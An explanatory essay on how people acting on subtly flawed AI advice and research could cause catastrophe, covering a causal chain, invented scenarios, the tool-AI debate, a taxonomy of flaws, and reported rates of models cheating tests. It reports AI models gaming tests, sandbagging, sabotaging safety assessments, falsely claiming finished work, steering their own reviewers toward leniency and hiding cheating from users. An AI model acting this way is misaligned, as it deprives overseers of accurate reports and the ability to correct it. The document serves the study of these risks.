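# Catastrophe through people acting on subtly flawed AI advice and research

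## How flawed AI advice could cause a catastrophe

Programmers, doctors, investors and civil servants already use summaries, forecasts, calculations and recommendations from language models to make decisions, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies use these models to carry out research. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, lists faulty code, false information and misleading advice among the AI failures that persist despite progress. Most such errors do little harm, because someone notices them or the decision is minor. A catastrophe could happen if a rare error goes unnoticed and affects a decision large enough to do enormous harm.

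An AI that gives bad advice could cause a catastrophe without controlling a weapon, a factory or a bank account. People hold the power throughout, but they use it while wrongly believing they know what will happen. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a different danger, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

In this section, a catastrophe is harm too great for a society to absorb, such as a war or famine that kills millions. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues or favours something other than what its developers or users intend. An AI is scheming when it does this covertly and strategically, for instance by behaving well in tests so that it will be released. Takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A superintelligence is an AI far more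 capable than any person at nearly all mental work. Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. "Advice" covers any AI output that people use to make decisions, including recommendations, analyses, forecasts, proofs and research results. Advice is flawed when it is wrong in a way that its users do not notice.

### The five links

The route from advice to catastrophe is a chain:

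1. An AI system produces advice.
2. The advice is flawed.
3. People trust it.
4. They act on it with large effect.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time.

This kind of catastrophe occurs only if every step in the chain happens, so a working safeguard at any one step is enough to prevent it. An institution can bar AI output from a class of decisions. For example, a government might rule that no AI-written assessment may reach the officials who decide on the use of nuclear weapons, though it would also lose any good advice the system would have given.

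The chain also breaks if the advice is right, but being right on average is not enough. An adviser that makes one error in a thousand answers does great harm if that error concerns an irreversible decision. Whether advice is flawed depends on whether the evidence supports it, not on the outcome. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because it rains. A risk estimate of one in a million, when the evidence supports one in a thousand, is flawed even if nothing ever goes wrong.

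Distrusting AI advice protects people only when the advice is wrong. A ministry that ignores everything its AI produces loses the good advice along with the bad, and will probably not keep that up for long. It needs a way to tell them apart, such as a second calculation by people who have not seen the first. Where no such check exists, organizations can still act on the advice at a small scale first. A ministry can try a policy in one district, and a company can release a product to a thousand users. A small trial exposes hidden errors while the harm is still tolerable. After a large action, the last protection is to correct the error, which requires someone to see the harm, trace it to its cause, and have both the authority and the time to stop it. There may be years to correct a bad tax rule, but there are only minutes to respond to a mistaken missile launch.

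The probability of catastrophe from a single decision is the probability that an AI advises on it, times the probability that the advice is then flawed, times the probability that people trust the flawed advice, and so on down the list. If each probability is one half, the product is about 3%. These values are arbitrary, but they show why this kind of catastrophe can look unlikely. The risk can be higher than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the later probabilities depend on the earlier ones. An error subtle enough to get past the official who acts on it will often get past a later reviewer too, especially if the reviewer consults the same AI. Second, governments and companies make many decisions, so a small probability for each can add up to a large one over a decade.

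Misuse falls outside the chain. Someone who asks an AI for help with a weapon and receives correct instructions has not been misled. An AI that breaks into a computer network by itself also falls outside it, because no person made a decision based on its advice.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the chain concrete and show how different its endings can be.

In Case A, a laboratory has trained a more capable successor to the AI model it already runs. Before release, it needs an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the successor is to be dangerous. The current model does most of the assessment, including designing the tests, analysing the results and drafting the argument. The argument has a gap, because a model that behaves well only under test would have produced the same results as a safe one. The laboratory's researchers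 read the draft, find it persuasive and deploy the successor. The successor is dangerous, and by the time anyone knows this, copies are running on too many machines to recall.

Case B is a crisis between two nuclear-armed states after a collision at sea. One government's AI system processes satellite images, intercepted signals and troop movements, and estimates a 90% chance of an attack within the day. The system has mistaken a defensive dispersal of missiles for preparations to fire. Ministers have only hours to decide, and they trust the assessment because it is detailed and its sources are real. They strike first, and the other side retaliates. No AI gains anything from the war, and the data centre that produced the assessment may well be among the targets.

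In Case C, a state plans to release an engineered insect that suppresses a crop pest. The insect spreads by itself through the wild, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Two safeguards are meant to keep the modification from spreading to the insects that pollinate the same crops, and each fails one time in a thousand. An AI system multiplies the two rates and reports a risk of one in a million. That calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but both depend on the same gene, so a mutation that disables one also disables the other. The true risk is about one in a thousand. The state relies on the AI's figure and releases the insect, the mutation occurs, and harvests fail across a continent.

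Case A may still end in takeover by the successor, even if the model that wrote the research neither wanted nor gained anything. Cases B and C involve no takeover. In all three, the advice could be wrong for any reason, from an honest mistake to deliberate sabotage. All three cases are hypothetical. Failures like those on heise's list are evidence that AI advice is often flawed, but it is so far an inference that people would trust such advice with millions of lives and fail to correct it.

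### The argument over "tool AI"

Early on, writers on AI safety argued over whether a system that only gives advice can be dangerous. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He had raised this idea in 2011, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay critical of the idea.

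Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to take it or change the settings. He generalised this into two short instruction sets, which both begin by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, explaining what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions score well. He thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a generally intelligent AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same AI as an agent. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the hope with a machine asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, to kill all humans or to cure all diseases, and the person who reads the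 list can refuse the first.

The plan in that example is easy to recognize as bad. Karnofsky conceded that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He denied only that there was reason to expect it to display its results in a deliberately misleading way. In terms of the five links, he accepted that the advice might be flawed and relied on its readers to catch the mistakes.

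Another objection in the same post is in tension with that reliance. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an immensely powerful AI, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were friendly to humanity, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument before switching the AI on. He put the probability of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them against results and adjust. This is close to Case A, with human authors in place of the AI. Yet he also expected a tool AI to help so much in thinking about friendly AI that it would make earlier theory on the subject moot. So by 2012 there was already a proposal to let an advisory AI do alignment research, and a good reason to fear taking a single irreversible step based on a safety argument that experts had approved.

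Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that showing someone a plan is a hard step in itself. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. Similarly, if an AI prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to take the answer on faith.

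The protein is a weaker example than it seems, because people can test it. A laboratory can make the protein and try it on cells, then on animals, then on a few patients, and will discover a wrong answer long before it does much harm. This makes it less important whether people trust the explanation. Yudkowsky's worry is more serious when people cannot test the result, as with the insect in Case C or the successor in Case A.

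Requiring an AI to give plans that people can understand may not prevent harm. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die of it soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions allows self-fulfilling prophecies, while one that rewards good outcomes allows falsehoods that bring about whatever fits the machine's definition of "good". He claimed that whoever builds the system has to translate the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics, where these problems recur, though he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

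A commenter under Karnofsky's post reached a similar conclusion without mathematics. The commenter thought that following an AI's driving directions is probably fine, but that people who follow big, complicated plans without really understanding them could unknowingly end up taking over the world. The commenter added that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from such plans, so caution would mean giving up much of that benefit.

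Karnofsky responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply by proposing a procedure. People would write a program that computes a policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. The printing and answering would use fixed algorithms so that neither serves a goal. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the policy appeared safe and desirable, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would repeat this process and automate more of it only after a long run of good policies. He thought experimenting would work better than relying on theory worked out in advance.

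Karnofsky framed the procedure around AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's predictions come from a vast mixture of programs whose inner representations people can't interpret. He also doubted that a superhuman planner could tell people what to do without calculating which statements would lead them to understand and which would lead them to misunderstand.

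The disagreement is about how far people can trust a plan that "appears safe". If people can judge a plan by reading it and questioning the machine, Karnofsky's loop catches errors while they are still easy to fix. Otherwise, people will keep adjusting the plan until it looks safe, whether or not it is. Neither man had a system to test, and both were picturing a planner that works through explicit options using a scoring rule someone had written. One clear strength of Karnofsky's procedure is that people carry out one policy after another and can learn from each before they automate more. They can't do this in cases A and C, because nobody can undo the first attempt.

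### Getting what people can measure

Modern AI systems acquire their habits from training, in which developers measure how well an output does and adjust the system towards outputs that do better. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that could result from this process. He thought the usual picture, of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

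Part 1 of Christiano's essay contrasts two tasks involving a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether he ought to vote for Alice is harder to improve this way, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano gives other examples of goals that are hard to measure, such as increasing someone's knowledge rather than reducing his feeling of uncertainty, and preventing crime rather than reducing reported crime. Trial and error has always favoured goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning increases that advantage because it can search through far more strategies than any institution could try.

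Training that rewards whatever advice people accept will push a system towards good advice where people can tell good from bad. Where they cannot, it pushes towards advice that is merely convincing, so the same training produces both the flaw and people's trust in the advice, which the chain treats as separate links. Christiano gives the example of investors who want their money to do some good in the world and end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking that it has.

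He expected people to fight back with some success by noticing the failures, improving the measurements and adding rules against manipulation. But as the whole system grew more complex, these repairs would become too difficult for human reasoning, and would be left to systems that were themselves trained by trial and error on measurable goals. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, and for a while they really would be getting richer. Correction fails gradually here, across millions of small decisions, while in Case B it fails in an afternoon.

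*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to treating Part 1 as likely enough to worry about, but presents none of them as decisive. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued more specifically in the comments on Christiano's post that the halfway state looks unstable. People who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to align the rest and undo the manipulation, and people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything else. His objection depends on whether people would recognise the manipulation while their tools still worked, and he and Christiano had only their judgement to go by on that question. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

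Readers have often taken Part 1 for a story without a takeover. Shulman complained that its wording encouraged this reading, and Christiano agreed that it was misleading. He expected AI systems to take control by force soon after the period Part 1 describes, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on that period because it was the last time anyone could have prevented the outcome. Part 1 is therefore closer to Case A, where bad advice lets AI systems take control, than to Case B, where no AI gains anything.

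Christiano describes damage spread across a whole society, while John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, describes a failure inside a single laboratory, which he calls "slop, not scheming". The laboratory relies on AI-written research that looks fine at first glance, mistakenly concludes that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, and builds a superintelligence.

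## Kinds of flaw, from honest mistake to deliberate sabotage

Wentworth's contrast between slop and scheming covers only two of the ways an AI system can give flawed advice. A system may also lack a fact, flatter its user, cover up unfinished work or hold back on purpose. The people who receive the advice often can't tell which of these has happened, because the text may be identical in each case. They still need to know, because a remedy for one cause can be useless for another.

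Two questions separate most of these causes. The first is whether the system in some sense registers the flaw, meaning that it contains information showing that the output is wrong. People might find this information by asking the system, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or examining its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The second is whether training rewarded the flaw, because the people or programs grading the system's work scored the flawed answer above an honest one.

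| Kind of flaw | What it is | Does the system register it? | Did training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An error from missing knowledge, context or ability | No | No |
| Slop | Output that looks fine at first glance and does not do the job, with no plan to deceive | Often not | Usually, because graders took it for good work |
| Sycophancy | Telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy | Sometimes | Yes, where graders preferred agreement |
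| Apparent-success-seeking | A learned tendency to make work look successful, at the expense of its being so | Often, at least once someone asks | Probably |
| Deliberate withholding of effort | Doing worse than the system can, on purpose and without admitting it | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Sabotage | Making work worse or misleading on purpose, to serve a hidden objective | Yes | Not necessarily |

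These kinds overlap. Slop is a kind of output, and apparent-success-seeking is a tendency that can produce it. Withholding effort becomes sabotage when it serves a hidden objective.

### One flawed assessment, six causes

The safety assessment in Case A overlooks the possibility that the successor behaves well only when tested. This could be an honest mistake. For example, the laboratory may not have told the current model that the successor's training data included descriptions of its tests. The current model would then see good behaviour in those tests as strong evidence of safety. The laboratory could prevent the error by telling the model what the training data included, and a more capable model might have thought to ask.

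If the assessment is slop, the model had every fact it needed but never worked out how a deceptive successor would have behaved in the tests. It wrote forty pages with charts and a discussion of limitations, as good assessments have, because graders had rewarded reports of this form during training. The graders had no time to redo the reasoning. Asking the model whether it is hiding anything would reveal nothing. The laboratory needs a reviewer to rebuild the argument from the data and, in the longer run, better grading.

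Sycophancy could produce the same draft. If the researchers mentioned in their request that they hoped to release the successor within a month, the model might read ambiguous evidence in their favour. The researchers can easily check for this by giving the same evidence to another copy of the model, telling it that they hope to delay the release, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

In the apparent-success-seeking version, the model tried to build a test for concealed behaviour and failed. It writes in its report that additional checks support the conclusion, and in a line near the end it leaves "further tests" for future work. A researcher will probably overlook that line unless they ask whether the test for concealed behaviour worked, in which case the model may well answer truthfully.

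Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately withholds effort, in this case by choosing not to build a test it could have built. An open refusal is a nuisance, but unlike sandbagging, it leaves the laboratory aware that the work is missing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6. To detect sandbagging, the laboratory could set similar tasks whose answers it already knows and look for unexplained drops in quality.

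Finally, the model may have sabotaged the assessment by designing tests that it expected the successor to pass, because the successor shares its hidden objective. Asking the model would not help, since it could lie to serve the same objective, and a more capable model would be better at hiding the gap in the tests. The laboratory has to treat the model as a possible adversary and rely on people or systems with no stake in the result.

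In every version, the researchers read a persuasive draft and release a dangerous successor. But more capability tends to make honest mistakes rarer and sabotage worse. Asking the AI directly may expose apparent-success-seeking but reveal nothing about slop.

### Misalignment and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. It treats misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, as a separate area of risk from mistakes, where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm.

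They use "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads internal activations, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI.

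By this definition, sycophancy is misalignment even without a plan behind it. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. They also imagine a trading system that is rewarded for profitable fraud and penalized only when someone catches it. It may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but this still counts as misalignment because training selected the false belief. So a flaw is generally misalignment if the system registers it or training rewarded it, and a mistake otherwise.

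Suppose a model reports that a job is finished when it has done only half of it, then admits this as soon as the user asks. A schemer would not behave that way. The case still counts as misalignment under DeepMind's definition, because the system apparently had the information that the job was incomplete when it wrote the report, and because training had probably rewarded similar reports. Readers who take "knowingly" in its everyday sense will assume the model was plotting, when it may only have a bad habit.

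The admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question may have prompted the model to recheck its work and detect the gap for the first time. To show that the model had detected the gap earlier, researchers would need evidence in its reasoning or activations from before the question.

The definition is harder to apply to Case C, in which an AI multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards that depend on the same gene. If nobody had told the AI about the shared gene, its error was a mistake. If the information was in its files but the AI was too weak to connect it with the calculation, the answer is less clear. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, which would make this a mistake too. But they also count bad training data and flawed beliefs among intrinsic reasons, so an AI that learned from careless textbooks to multiply failure rates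 would be misaligned. They acknowledge that their risk areas overlap, but here nobody could tell from the AI's report alone whether the error was a mistake or misalignment.

The label matters because Shah and colleagues recommend different remedies for misalignment and mistakes. For misalignment they propose informed oversight, in which overseers learn everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and use it to judge the output correctly. An overseer might ask an AI for the main side effects of its plan. Informed oversight can't reveal a harm that the system doesn't represent, such as the unexpectedly destructive properties of a new compound. For mistakes they recommend more capable systems, keeping AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, automatic checks on actions, and deployment in stages.

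### Overselling in practice

Models in real use also oversell their work, as the model in that test did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described this in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often for research or other large tasks that a program cannot easily grade. He often let them run unsupervised for long periods, with one AI planning and others doing the work.

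In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that its functions could run asynchronously (one can wait while others continue) and users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

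Other cases followed the same pattern. An AI ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another wrote questions meant to take several steps to answer, but included an intermediate answer in the text of each one. It displayed a neat sample without comment when asked to show some data, but identified the problem at once when asked whether there were any issues. Greenblatt also set up software that would not let a model stop until it had output a promise that it had thoroughly completed the task. The model sometimes output the promise when it was false.

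A natural defence is to have a second AI review the work. Greenblatt found that this helped, and that a reviewer told to distrust existing write-ups gave a reasonable picture in simple cases but often failed on harder work. When the working AI launched the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the AI had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers missed much more without such a warning. Reviewers' scores could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. When Greenblatt once had a model merge several competing solutions, it did not mention that one of them owed its high score to blatant cheating, though it confirmed this as soon as he asked.

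He called the tendency apparent-success-seeking. He thought it was a jumble of habits that had earned good grades in training, and he saw no sign of a coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage. He suspected that the main cause was poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge unreliably. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way, although he called the false promise a lie. He would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving like this, but he warned that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI systems.

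Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and where checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it. The assessment in Case A is a task of that kind.

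All this is based mainly on the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, and partly on what others told him. He said his usage was unusual and probably made the problems more common or more visible. He did not count failures across a fixed set of tasks, and he often couldn't tell misalignment from lack of ability. His account is good evidence that this behaviour occurs when people push models to their limits, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users encounter it.

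### How often models cheat

Companies publish more systematic counts in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests that grade the code. It then repeats the exercise with an instruction not to cheat. A summary by a reader, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), gives the results below, arranged here from the lowest rate under that instruction to the highest:

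| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

All ten figures are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 trials per figure. If so, the default rates of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differ by only three trials, too few to rank the models. Also assuming 40 trials, the instruction lowered the count for Opus 4.7 from 18 to 5, a drop that is hard to explain by chance.

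These tasks can't be solved honestly, so lack of skill doesn't explain why a model cheats instead of reporting failure. An instruction reduces the cheating, so the model can apparently tell cheating from honest failure in many cases. This supports Greenblatt's impression that the relevant information is often in the system. The absence of any sign of a larger plan also supports it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports made-up input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted, but no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

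Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran a test that is closer to measuring flawed advice because it counts false statements to the user. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* (2026), GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor GPT-5.4. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because a model can cheat on a test and admit it, or make a false claim without cheating.

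*GPT 5.5* (TheZvi, 2026) reports from the system card that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, though it also made more of them. So a model's knowledge of the world can improve while its reports on its own work get worse. The article with Apollo's result also reports that when GPT-5.5 did not answer an expert-level question fully correctly, its answer was plainly wrong 86% of the time, rather than partly wrong or an admission of ignorance. The figure for Opus 4.7 was 36%.

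Figures for later models measure different things. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from its own employees, or about one in 400 (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 2026). The rate was far higher than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's examples included making up research results. Forkast, a news site, reports that the model often described its strategies as cheating in its private reasoning and left them out of its summaries for users.

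METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026). METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Its estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered none of these values reliable. The cheating therefore damaged the kind of evidence a laboratory needs for an overall safety assessment.

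Anthropic's models may have moved the other way. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of that model's system card, finds a clear improvement in honesty, especially when the model works on tasks by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Greenblatt had found the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 too favourable when he compared them with his own experience, so such a general verdict does not settle whether his forecast is coming true. Settling that would require tests on tasks as hard to check as his.

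### Random and systematic failure

A laboratory can catch some flaws by asking the same question several times. Suppose the model in Case A has a 30% chance of overlooking the gap in each draft of the assessment, independently of the others. If it writes five drafts, the chance that it overlooks the gap in all of them is only about 0.2%. But if the model overlooks the gap because of a habit from training, it will probably do so in all five drafts, and their agreement will make the researchers more confident in the flawed assessment.

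Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in AI answers is random. They started from a standard result in statistics about the average squared error over many attempts at the same task:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors are entirely random.

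Suppose the right answer is 10. A consistent model answers 13 half the time and 17 the other half. Its average is 15, so its squared bias is 25, its variance is 4, and its error-incoherence is 4/29, or about 14%. A scattered model answers 1 or 21 equally often, which gives a squared bias of 1, a variance of 100 and an error-incoherence of about 99%. The scattered model is much worse on a single attempt, with an expected squared error of 101 compared with 29 for the consistent model. But averaging 25 independent answers reduces the scattered model's error to 5 and the consistent model's to about 25.

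The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included real software problems and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

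In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

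This would be fairly good news for people who take advice from AI. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical when an AI acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. But a laboratory that wants advice can collect thirty drafts before it acts on any of them.

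However, the result may not carry over to tasks that are hard to check. The main measurements needed tasks with a clear right answer, because bias has no meaning without one. The researchers also split bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believed the second gap was insignificant in their tasks, but worried that it would come to dominate as models improve where grading is poor. A safety assessment that graders can't judge properly is such a case, so the study gives little reason to expect slop or apparent-success-seeking to be random.

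A model without a wrong goal can also make the same error consistently. Every draft of the risk calculation in Case C might multiply the two failure rates because textbooks teach it that way. Overselling can look random if the model gives a different excuse each time, even though every excuse favours the model's own work. A laboratory that compares drafts should therefore check whether their errors lean in one direction as well as whether the drafts disagree.

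### Lack of skill or lack of effort

A model that writes a bad safety assessment may lack the ability to write a better one, or it may have the ability and not use it. Shah and colleagues consider lack of ability much the smaller danger, because they find it relatively implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm. They argue that defences built to withstand human attackers should also withstand errors, that ordinary safety engineering already contains most accidents, and that mistakes should become rarer as systems become more capable.

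They make two exceptions. The first is research that produces a harmful technology before anyone understands the danger, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). The second is military use, where competition may push states to deploy AI despite the risks. The first closely matches Case C and the second Case B. Case A arguably belongs with the first, since a dangerous successor is also a harmful technology whose makers failed to recognise the danger. The reassurance is strongest where people can test a system in stages or contain its errors, which they can't do in these three cases.

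Greenblatt's observations suggest several reasons to worry more about lack of effort than about lack of skill. The parts his models skipped were typically the harder ones, where nobody could easily see whether the work was complete. Errors from lack of skill also gather in the hard parts of a task, but not necessarily in the parts a reviewer is least likely to check. If a model works below its ability, a laboratory also needs a more capable one to get the same useful work. Greenblatt thinks the risk of scheming and the damage it could do depend mostly on underlying capability, so the laboratory would take on more danger for no extra benefit. A more capable model can also write a more convincing account of work it hasn't done.

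A model that has the skill but didn't make the effort can still be brought to do better work. Greenblatt's models usually admitted the gaps when he asked, and a combination of instructions and extra checks, tailored to the particular problem, resolved roughly 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. If a model lacks the skill, questioning it won't produce a better answer. The obvious remedy is a more capable model, but in Case A that is the successor whose safety is in doubt.

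Lack of effort is only part of Greenblatt's case. He also expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which even very capable AI systems do poor work that looks good in fields where people struggle to judge it. He leaves open whether this would mainly be a failure of ability or of alignment, and thinks the systems might not be aware that their work is poor. Unlike the mistakes Shah and colleagues describe, these flaws might persist as models improve, because the work would still be hard to grade.

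For current models on coding tasks, the evidence points towards low effort rather than inability, since an instruction not to cheat changes the results so much. The evidence on conceptual research is much thinner. Greenblatt has the impression that models barely try on such work, but he can't reliably separate this from inability. Researchers could test this by giving models questions whose answers people have found but not yet published, and seeing whether stronger instructions and closer checks improve the results. A large improvement would suggest that effort had been lacking.

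On the tasks that are hardest to check, the two causes may have the same origin. A model learns from its grades both how to do good research and whether to make the effort. If graders can't tell a sound safety assessment from a persuasive one, training will not reliably teach either. The laboratory in Case A will then get a flawed assessment, whichever cause it blames.

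## How flawed AI advice differs from ordinary human error

People acted on bad advice long before AI existed. Governments have gone to war over faulty intelligence, and doctors have prescribed treatments that harmed their patients. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Flawed AI advice may therefore be an old problem for which societies already have remedies, such as second opinions, peer review and experiment.

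Human research gives this objection some support. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a study like a medical test. The chance that a positive result is true depends on how often the test errs and on what share of the tested hypotheses are true. Under his assumptions, most positive results are false in most settings. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same main title, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect. But they found his argument partly circular, because his model lets no study supply more than modest evidence. A survey cited by Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, does not depend on that model. Of 166 links between genes and diseases studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

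A fair comparison is between AI advice and advice from real experts, who also make mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They accept that human research contains errors, but they expect reviewers to miss more of the errors in AI research, even if no AI is scheming. One reason is that training favours errors that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people do not expect, may come to use arguments that nobody can follow, and produce more work than reviewers can read. The studies behind a safety assessment may also all share the same error. Similarly, many users outside the laboratory can get the same wrong advice from one system.

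### Errors that pass review

Reviewers remove the errors they can see, so the errors that remain are the convincing ones. How much this matters depends on how often the AI gets the task right. In the invented example below, an AI keeps writing drafts until one passes review. Reviewers accept every sound draft and reject every visibly wrong one.

| Task | Sound drafts | Wrong but convincing | Visibly wrong | Share of accepted drafts that are sound |
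|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Easy | 50% | 5% | 45% | 91% |

On the hard task, six drafts in a hundred can pass, and only one of those six is sound. The reviewers are no more gullible here than on the easy task, since convincing errors make up 5% of drafts in both. With *s* for the share of sound drafts and *c* for the share of convincing errors, the chance that an accepted draft is sound is

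s / (s + c)

To raise this chance to 90% on the hard task, the reviewers would have to let convincing errors through in only about 0.11% of drafts, down from 5%.

A laboratory that keeps asking for drafts until one passes accepts a flawed draft 83% of the time. If it gives up after five rejections, it accepts a flawed draft about 22% of the time. If it asks for only one draft, it accepts a flawed one 5% of the time. A single draft that passes is still 83% likely to be flawed, but 94% of the time the laboratory ends up with no argument, which is safer than having a false one.

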